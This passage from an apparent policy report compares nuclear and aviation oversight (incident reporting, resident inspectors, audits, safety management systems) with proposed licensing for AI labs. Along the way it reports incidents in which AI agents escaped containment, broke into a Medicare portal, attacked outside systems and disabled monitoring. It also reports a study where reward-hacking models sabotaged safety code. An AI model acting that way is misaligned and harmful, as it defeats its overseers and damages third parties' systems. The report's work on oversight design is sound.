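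OpenAI did improve in other ways. In July its agents had internet access for 11 days before anyone noticed, whereas the company says it contained the September escape. It also attacked its own defenses before resuming, which was much better evidence that they worked than a list of completed repairs. It should have done this thoroughly before August 28, and a regulator could have made it a condition of the restart.

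Some of this evidence still comes only from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that in October the company also disclosed two cases in which models had switched off monitoring systems during a task. OpenAI's November policy of keeping frontier training off the live internet addresses the two escapes more directly than the August measures did.

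Anthropic's August 31 post described a similar response on a smaller scale, in which the company halted its outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic later admitted that its models had also been reckless. Under Criterion XVI, that admission should reopen the case, because disconnecting a test machine corrects a configuration mistake but not a model's recklessness.

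### Can anyone find the cause of learned behavior?

Engineers can cut open a cracked nozzle and see how the crack grew, but nobody can yet tell from a model's weights why it attacked a website. Researchers can sometimes identify internal signals linked to a particular behavior. OpenAI has plausible explanations: its tests included impossible tasks, its training encouraged persistence, and the research model trained while agents had the message board. Showing which of these mattered is much harder.

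Experiments can help find a fault's cause and a remedy. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a model on real coding exercises that it could pass by cheating, after giving it documents that explained the cheats. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated ways, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. However, the researchers had partly arranged the fault themselves, so they knew where to look.

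Investigating a real incident would cost more. Testing three suspected causes separately and in every combination would take eight training runs (2³), and a frontier model is far too expensive to train eight times. Smaller models would be cheaper to train but might not behave the same way.

A lab can reduce a behavior without knowing its cause. OpenAI reported that in preliminary experiments, models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of the original rate when they used the instructions and software that customers get instead of the simpler setup for research tests. This change is easy to make, but the tendency may return if someone removes the instructions or gives the model a longer task.

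Licensing rules should let a lab record that it has not found the cause of a fault. Otherwise, labs would have a reason to write down a convenient cause and close the case. A lab that uses this option should have to keep the model under tighter containment and show that the containment works without the model's cooperation. An outsider could check this by attacking the containment, which is easier than judging a theory about what the model learned.

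### Deadlines for reporting

Nuclear licensees and airlines must also report serious events to the government. The table compares their deadlines with those in three sets of AI rules.

| Rule | What the company must report | First report | Written follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 (nuclear) | Emergencies and other listed events, including serious damage to a main safety barrier | Within 1 hour of declaring an emergency; mostly 4 or 8 hours for other events | Within 60 days, with causes and planned corrections |
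| 49 CFR Part 830 (aviation) | Accidents and listed serious incidents, such as a fire in flight | Immediately, to the NTSB | Within 10 days of an accident; for an incident, only if the NTSB asks |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No fixed date |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | No fixed date |
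| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

A nuclear licensee must phone the NRC within hours of an event, when it may know very little, and has 60 days to work out what happened. SB 53 gives a lab 15 days to report an incident but does not set a date for a full account of the cause.

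The definition of a reportable event matters even more than the deadline for reporting it. Nuclear rules required the operator of Davis-Besse to report the hole there, although it had hurt nobody. SB 53 mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe, so many near misses would go unreported. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, and even this is reportable only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

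### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent the task of researching medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament:

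- June 19, Australian time: the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- August 12: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- September 10: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for tips from the public.
- September 11: the agency's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
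- September 15: they confirm that the portal has a security flaw.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the government announced it on September 24. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government had not detected the breach itself.

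OpenAI told Information Age that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence the agent accessed patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But OpenAI had known about the incident for at least 29 days, and the portal had remained open to anyone else who found the same flaw.

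Counting from August 12, the deadlines in the table would have expired on August 15 in New York, August 17 under the EU Code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, and August 27 in California. None of them clearly applied, because New York's law was not yet in force, the breach does not fit California's definition, and it may not have been a serious incident under the EU Code. All three rules require reports to a government office, but none sets a deadline for warning the owner of the system.

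Once a lab confirms that its agent entered someone else's system without permission, its license should require it to phone the regulator and the system's owner, and later to explain the cause in writing. The deadlines could be 24 hours for the calls and 60 days for the written explanation. A regulator with a duty officer could have found the right person in Canberra far faster than an email to a public inbox did.

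Labs may object that they would have to report many trivial events before understanding them. By October 23, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, or roughly one a day since it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could handle that many reports, and the lab would have confirmed each case before the reporting period began.

### Protecting people who speak up

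Confidential reporting works only while managers want to hear about problems. When they don't, employees need legal protection to report them outside the company. In the nuclear industry, 10 CFR 50.7 provides that protection, and California's SB 53 gives some AI employees similar rights.

| | 10 CFR 50.7 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of licensees, applicants and their contractors | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
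| What they may report | Possible violations of nuclear safety law | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| Whom they may tell | Their employer, the NRC, Congress or an official proceeding | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| What happens after retaliation | The Labor Department can order reinstatement and back pay; the NRC can fine the company or act against its license | The employee can sue for a court order and legal fees |

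SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors. The nuclear rule protects more people, giving a contractor's welder the same right to call the NRC as the plant's own safety manager. SB 53 does not cover contractors' employees or AI engineers whose jobs do not involve critical safety risks. Other California laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much dangerous conduct at a lab may be legal.

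The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers shows the limits of both laws. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company fired them on October 1 on suspicion of passing details of its model designs to an outside AI safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The three deny leaking anything. They say they had warned the company about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control, and that it never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

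Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Under the nuclear rule, the Labor Department would investigate. If the employee showed that a protected report had contributed to the firing, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. SB 53 sets the same standard of proof, but the employee has to sue. Neither law clearly protects someone who takes even a serious concern to an outside researcher.

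The effect on other employees may be worse than the loss of three researchers. One of the three said publicly that she feared colleagues would now be too afraid to be honest with auditors, The Hans India reports. Companies have good reason to protect model designs, which competitors and foreign governments want. Anthropic's agreement to give METR's staff access close to an employee's also excludes model architectures, Hindustan Times reports. An employee who believes a new architecture will hide a model's reasoning therefore needs someone outside the company who can lawfully hear the details. NRC staff with security clearances can receive classified information from a worried nuclear worker, and a regulator of AI labs would need people with similar authority to receive trade secrets.

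## Inspectors on site and outside auditors

The NRC stations inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant, so a worker who wants to report a problem can usually find one on site. The FAA assigns an office to supervise each large airline. No government inspector works full-time inside an AI lab, but in the autumn of 2026 some labs began to admit outside assessors under contracts that the labs themselves negotiated.

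### Resident inspectors

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. It has traditionally kept at least two at each site and moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee. A resident inspector might read the overnight control-room log, sit in on the meeting where managers discuss new faults, and then watch a pump test. Specialists from the regional office visit to examine subjects such as fire protection.

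Under 10 CFR 50.70, the licensee must give the NRC a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector. After an identity check, and subject to the usual security and radiation rules, the inspector gets "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". At a power reactor, employees may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

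A lab could give an inspector an office and a login within days, but inspecting without warning would be harder. Computer systems record who opens a file, so an inspector who read one agent's logs might alert the team running it. A license would have to require the lab to hide the inspector's activity from everyone except a few security staff.

### Colored findings and the action matrix

Since 2000 the NRC has graded faults under its Reactor Oversight Process. For most, staff estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core and assign a color based on the result.

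| Color | Added chance of core damage per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

A published table, the Action Matrix, then determines how the NRC responds. A plant with only green results gets the normal inspections. One or two white findings bring an extra inspection, and a yellow finding brings a larger one. A red finding, or more than one yellow, leads to a review of how the whole plant is run. The NRC does not allow a plant in the last column of the matrix to operate. Browns Ferry in Alabama received a red finding in 2011, after a valve in an emergency cooling system had probably been stuck for more than a year. One of its reactors stayed under heavy oversight until early 2014.

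Publishing the matrix makes it harder for a company to argue its way out of an inspection and for the NRC to go easy on it. But the color ratings depend on what inspectors notice, and Davis-Besse's were all green shortly before workers found the hole in its reactor lid.

An AI regulator couldn't copy the thresholds, because nobody can calculate how much a lab's fault adds to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. It could instead grade a fault by how many barriers remained. A finding might be white if an agent got past one control but others held, yellow if it gained internet access that the lab had not allowed, and red if it entered someone else's system or copied model weights. On that scale, what an OpenAI team saw in late May 2026 would have been yellow, and inspectors would have arrived about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Labs could produce the evidence, since the grade depends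 only on what an agent has already done.

### How the FAA watches an airline

The FAA assigns each large airline to a certificate management office, where inspectors specialize in areas such as flight operations and maintenance. The inspectors don't work inside the airline, but the regulations let them inspect it at any time or place, and a crew must let an inspector with the right credentials into the cockpit. In 2020 the FAA had roughly 4,000 safety inspectors, who also covered charter companies, repair shops, flight schools and pilots.

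FAA inspectors used to concentrate on whether an airline followed specific rules. They now also judge whether it can find and control its own risks, using the FAA handbook chapter *Safety Management System* (2026). They check, for example, whether one person clearly has authority over a process and whether the airline measures the results. They also rate how mature the airline's safety management system is, and an inspector who trusts an airline to manage its risks can spend more time elsewhere. The FAA doesn't use the rating to decide whether an airline may expand, and an airline can't use its own risk assessment as an excuse for breaking another rule.

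Inspectors have trusted airlines too much before. In February 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Southwest Airlines had carried more than 17 million passengers on used aircraft without confirming that the planes met US standards. FAA inspectors had accepted the airline's argument that the risk was low, and the FAA had not given them adequate guidance on judging an airline's risk assessments or safety culture. A 2021 report on American Airlines found that inspectors had accepted corrective actions that did not address the causes of maintenance faults. The handbook now has a chapter on assessing safety culture, which fills that gap in the guidance, at least on paper.

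A new AI regulator would have no long safety record to check its judgment against, so in the first few years it should not inspect a lab less often because the lab has a well-written safety management system.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people, including experts on loan from other plants, to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team watches people work and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

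INPO does not publish the ratings, but chief executives learn their peers' ratings at a private annual meeting. The ratings also affect the premiums plants pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities own together.

The utilities also had a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owner of every large reactor must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

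INPO has also depended on the NRC. For years it warned Philadelphia Electric about poor management at the company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning letter, and the two top executives left early the next year.

### David Victor's case for an AI version

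David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that AI companies should copy INPO. He disclosed that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board. In his account, one job of regulation is to learn about new risks and help companies avoid them, which INPO does, and the other is to impose rules and penalties. He thinks INPO worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than no review.

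Victor admits that labs won't want to lend their best engineers to competitors or let trade secrets leave with them. He would hire engineers who worry about AI safety, pay them enough to stay, and start with a few large companies working in the United States. A larger problem, which he also raises, is that nuclear companies cooperated partly because they feared stricter regulation, and the government may no longer be able to credibly threaten AI companies with it.

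AI labs also lack the other conditions that helped INPO. Utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so a utility lost little by helping another run its reactors better, whereas labs compete for the same customers and staff. Labs do not share liability for one another's accidents, and they own no insurer that rewards good ratings. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, supports outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work but does not inspect its members.

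An AI version of INPO could still help labs learn from one another's near misses, and engineers might speak more freely if the findings stayed private. The public couldn't use private findings to check a lab, though, so peer review could supplement a government inspector but not replace one.

### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would accept them too. Anthropic soon announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR points out that Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its tools to businesses.

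METR has shown that embedding an outside assessor in an AI company can work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several weaknesses that the company didn't know about.

Outside evaluators have mostly tested nearly finished models through an interface like the one customers use. Critics say this is too late because dangerous behavior may appear during training or while the lab uses a model internally (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack supports this criticism. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specializes in deceptive AI, adds that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, because models may recognize tests.

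A lab nearly always knows more about its own training runs than an outsider does. Apollo Research accepts this but argues that detecting whether a model is hiding its aims takes different skills from building the model, and that outsiders can develop those skills by working with several labs. They can do that only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry.

### What OpenAI agreed to

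OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16. The announcement came within days of a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors have different jobs:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists its questions: whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.
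- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring, though the terms were not final when OpenAI announced the program.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check whether trained models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

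Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI started the program voluntarily, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looks like contract work. OpenAI presented the program as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which he takes as a sign of retreat. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the assessors, likewise describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

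The table compares these arrangements with the powers of a resident inspector.

| | NRC resident inspector | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the person | The NRC | The assessor, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Length of stay | Up to seven years, then a successor | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Same as regular plant employees | Agreed models, records and questions; OpenAI decides on further requests |
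| Conversations with staff | Anyone at the plant | For Apollo, employees OpenAI has approved |
| Surprise | Staff may not announce an inspector's arrival | Dates agreed in advance |
| Publication | NRC publishes reports, except for security details | Assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| After a serious finding | NRC can fine the company or order a shutdown | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |

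The assessors can run experiments on a model and read its raw reasoning, and they probably know more about AI than any inspector a government could hire quickly. Apollo may publish its conclusions even if OpenAI withholds the evidence, and OpenAI agreed not to request redactions just because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of OpenAI's board will get its full findings. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the kind that attacked Hugging Face.

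The restrictions on conversations matter most. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't raise concerns with the assessors in confidence, whereas a nuclear worker can do so with the resident inspector. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

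OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that, as OpenAI acknowledged, METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. OpenAI has to protect its trade secrets, and a limited first trial is reasonable, but the terms are too weak for a license because the company decides what its assessors can see.

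A short stay can also miss lapses. Suppose a lab averages two bad weeks a year, at random times, when tired staff dismiss serious alarms. An assessor on site for six weeks would have about a 24% chance of being there during part of one (1 − e^(−2 × 7/52)), while an inspector who stayed a year would have about an 87% chance. Logs would later reveal some of these lapses, but not the unrecorded ones.

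Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would get whatever they ask for unless the lab gives a specific reason for refusing, and could eventually take serious unresolved problems to the government. Their role would be close to a resident inspector's, except that they would work for a private organization and the lab would have to agree to the arrangement.

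*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. A license should limit the delay, perhaps to 90 days, and require the assessor to tell the regulator about the problem immediately.

### Three rules on outside audits

Embedded assessors study how a lab works day to day, whereas an auditor typically checks a company against a written standard at set intervals. Three recent American measures deal with auditors:

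| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, effective January 2027 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Voluntary agreement |
| Whom it covers | Large frontier developers | AI auditors | Six technology companies |
| Main duty | Hire a third party every year to audit compliance | Enroll with the state before doing audits that state law requires | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices |
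| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | Not covered | The company |

Only Illinois requires developers to be audited. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, but the law largely leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks, so a lab that consistently follows its own weak rules could pass.

AB 1405 would have the state keep a list of auditors and let people report misconduct by anyone on it, a useful provision that the other two lack. It would not require any lab to hire an auditor.

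The accord is the least precise, since a company can count an evaluator of its models as its outside auditor, although you learn little about how a company handles alarms by testing its models. Under the signatories' timetable, an auditor hired at the deadline would have only a month before the first compliance review is due, and an independent evaluation of a single model often needs at least 20 business days under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

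### Levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from reading documents that the company selected to searching its systems for signs of deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers which kind they are getting. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly learn about particular systems. This matched best practice in January 2026, when they wrote, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, which they want the leading labs to reach soon, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company.

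At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, technically or organizationally. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example after the lab changes the model.

A license could require AAL-2 now and a higher level later, but an AAL-2 audit might reassure people too much. Auditors at that level could still miss a fault that nobody at the lab had noticed, such as the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment, unless they tested the system themselves.

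### Who has the expertise, who pays and who chooses

The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says only a few dozen organizations worldwide evaluate AI models. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear systems, told NPR that people with enough knowledge to do this work will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research center with some lab staff, that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and that it gets free access to some AI products. These ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but disclosure and limits on moving between a lab and its auditor help.

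A regulator would need few inspectors. Stationing ten people at each of six labs, at $600,000 per person, would cost $36 million a year. That would be 0.6% of the labs' combined research spending if each spent only $1 billion a year. Recruiting 60 people who could earn far more at the labs would be harder than funding their positions. An AI regulator could begin by hiring network security specialists, who are easier to find, to check containment, monitoring and access controls. It could contract with firms such as METR to study the models.

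Labs could pay for inspections and audits without controlling them. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but a licensee can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. Financial auditing used to have weaker protections. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from consulting for it, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from most consulting for the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would deserve scrutiny under a similar rule.

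Evaluators who refuse payment can still depend on a lab, because they need its permission to do their work. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, five business days to examine Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

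The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse so that labs don't choose their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit body that would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much like the board that oversees financial auditors.

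The clearinghouse would stop labs from picking lenient auditors, but because paying its fee is optional, the labs with the most to hide could stay out. Requiring labs to pay the fee and accept the assigned audit as conditions of a license would close that gap. A lab should still be able to object to an assigned auditor who works for a competitor or has failed a security check, as long as the clearinghouse makes the final decision.

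## Safety gains, paper compliance and cost

Airlines and nuclear plants have become much safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to show how much of the improvement came from rules on management. Boeing's safety system looked sound on paper, yet an aircraft left the factory without the bolts meant to hold part of it in place. Inspectors, auditors and the records they check also cost money.

### What the FAA expected from safety management systems

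Before it required airlines to have an SMS, the FAA reviewed accidents from fiscal years 2001 to 2010. Its staff identified 123 with causes that an SMS could have helped to control. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the rule that introduced Part 5, also estimates costs and benefits for the roughly 90 airlines it covered, in 2010 dollars:

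| | Total, 2014–2023 | Discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $205.0–472.3 million | $104.9–241.9 million |
| Cost of setting up and running the systems | $224.3 million | $135.1 million |
| Cost of fixing the hazards they find | Not estimated | Not estimated |

After discounting, which gives less weight to later years, the rule could produce anything from a net loss of about $30 million to a net gain of about $107 million. This range overstates the rule's net benefit, because the benefits depend on airlines fixing the hazards they find, but the costs leave out the fixes. At the FAA's value of $8.9 million per life saved, preventing one crash like Colgan Air's, which killed 50 people, would be worth about $445 million, roughly twice the rule's undiscounted cost.

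All this was a forecast, based partly on people reviewing accident reports in hindsight. When the FAA extended Part 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations to manufacturers and smaller operators in 2024, it estimated the cost at $47.4 million a year and put no dollar value on the benefits.

### What researchers have found since

Lynda Robson and colleagues published a systematic review in 2007 of management systems for workplace health and safety, which resemble an SMS but mainly protect employees. They found 23 relevant articles in eight databases and kept the 13 that met their quality standard, though only one was of high quality. The results were generally favorable and none showed harm, but the reviewers declined to recommend for or against the systems because there were few studies, most were weak, and they covered very different programs.

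The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents, reviewed the research on safety management systems (SMS) in 2012. It found few good evaluations and could not tell whether an SMS reduced accidents in high-risk transport. Companies with well-run systems tended to have better safety performance, but the studies disagreed about which parts of a system mattered most.

Many such studies compare companies that have a system with companies that don't. A company that adopts one voluntarily probably already cares more about safety, so some of the system's apparent benefit may come from things its managers would have done anyway.

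The airlines' safety record doesn't show whether Part 5 made flying safer either. According to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government-industry group, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, before Part 5 existed. Airlines had installed better instruments to warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft, and had begun to search flight recorder data for hazards. The FAA found that by 2011, 59 of the 90 airlines already had an Aviation Safety Action Program for at least one group of employees. Part 5 therefore required much of what many airlines already did.

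From the Colgan Air crash in February 2009 until January 2025, accidents on US passenger airlines killed only two passengers. Most of that period came before March 2018, the deadline for airlines to have a complete safety management system (SMS). Accidents this rare are also a poor test of whether a rule works. If airlines averaged one fatal accident every two years and a new rule had no effect, they would still have two or fewer in a decade about 12% of the time (e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 12.5)), and the rule would appear to have at least halved the rate.

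A safety management system (SMS) can collect evidence of a hazard for years without anyone acting on it. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA's air traffic organization, which runs air traffic control there, has its own SMS. The NTSB found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had this data but did not move the helicopter route before the collision.

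### Boeing

Boeing set up a safety management system (SMS) before the law required one. After the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, Congress ordered a panel of experts to review the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed over 250 people, and reported in February 2024.

A panel that reviewed Boeing found that the company's written safety management system (SMS) procedures followed the FAA's framework and the international one. But the procedures and training kept changing, which confused employees, and they did not ensure that everyone understood their part in the system. Senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently. The panel also concluded that managers could still retaliate against the Boeing employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, for example through decisions about pay.

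While the panel was finishing its work, on January 5, 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September so that a contractor could repair rivets. Boeing's procedure required a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody made the record.

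In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow that procedure consistently. It also blamed the FAA, whose audits failed to make Boeing correct repeated faults in the same procedure. Boeing's voluntary SMS had not dealt with the risk. After the accident, the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

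### Why Boeing matters for AI labs

In the months before a lab releases a model, it resembles Boeing more than an airline, because it is still building and changing its product. A researcher might open a network connection to repair a test, as Boeing's workers opened the door plug, and forget to record it. The test would then run while everyone assumed the connection was closed. Lab employees also judge the safety of their own company's models, so they could face the same pressure from managers as the Boeing engineers who work on the FAA's behalf.

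An auditor who compared Boeing's SMS manual with Part 5 would have found little wrong. The auditor would have learned more by picking a plane on the factory floor whose parts had been disturbed and asking for the paperwork. At a lab, missing approvals would be as informative as missing bolts, and easier to find. An inspector could pick ten changes to a containment system from the automatic logs and check whether each one was approved and later tested.

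The FAA's limit on Boeing's production is also worth copying. It let the company keep working while it fixed its problems, and gave it a strong financial reason to finish fixing them. A regulator could similarly cap the number of agents a lab runs at once until the lab corrects a fault.

### What nuclear quality assurance costs

Nuclear plants also improved. A typical US reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Appendix B had been in force since 1970, so it can't explain the timing by itself. Peer review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, better maintenance and the changes after Three Mile Island all came later. Zimmer and Davis-Besse both had quality assurance programs when their failures occurred.

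The cost of those programs is hard to isolate, but it is easier to explain why nuclear-grade parts are expensive. Suppose a relay sells for $200, and proving that a batch is fit for a safety system costs $20,000. A utility that needs 10 relays pays $2,200 each, 11 times the ordinary price. If it needed 1,000, the testing would add only $20 to each. Few nuclear plants buy that many, and suppliers with a program that meets NQA-1 are now scarce.

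Paperwork also raises costs. In 2017 the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, estimated that the average nuclear plant spent at least $8.6 million a year complying with regulations, in addition to NRC fees. That figure covers all federal rules, so quality assurance accounts for only part of it.

The cost of rework is even harder to attribute. Georgia's two new Vogtle reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and crews there had to redo some of the electrical work. If a quality assurance check finds a safety cable laid too close to another one, the builder has to pay to move it. But poor work caused that expense, and the repair would probably cost more after the plant opened.

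Studies of construction costs mix quality assurance with other causes:

- Bernard Cohen, a physicist who favored nuclear power, wrote in 1990 that new requirements had raised the steel needed for a plant by 41% and the concrete by 27% between the early and late 1970s. These are mostly costs of stricter designs, and a plant would pay them even if nobody kept a quality record.
- Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), using five decades of US data, found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers caused over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Quality assurance belongs in that category, but so do delays and bad scheduling. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.
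- Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) compared reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in several of them than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, which built its plants to codes based largely on American ones.

The South Korean result suggests that nuclear quality rules don't make plants unaffordable by themselves. But in 2012 South Korea's nuclear operator discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts, and it shut down two reactors to replace some of those parts. More reactors stopped in 2013 because of forged cable test results. Some of the savings may therefore have come from skipping required quality checks.

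AI labs would pay less than airlines and nuclear plants for some of the same controls, because software can check a file's fingerprint or log a change at almost no cost each time. Expert judgment would cost them more, since few people can tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability is any good.

### How the NRC is changing its rules

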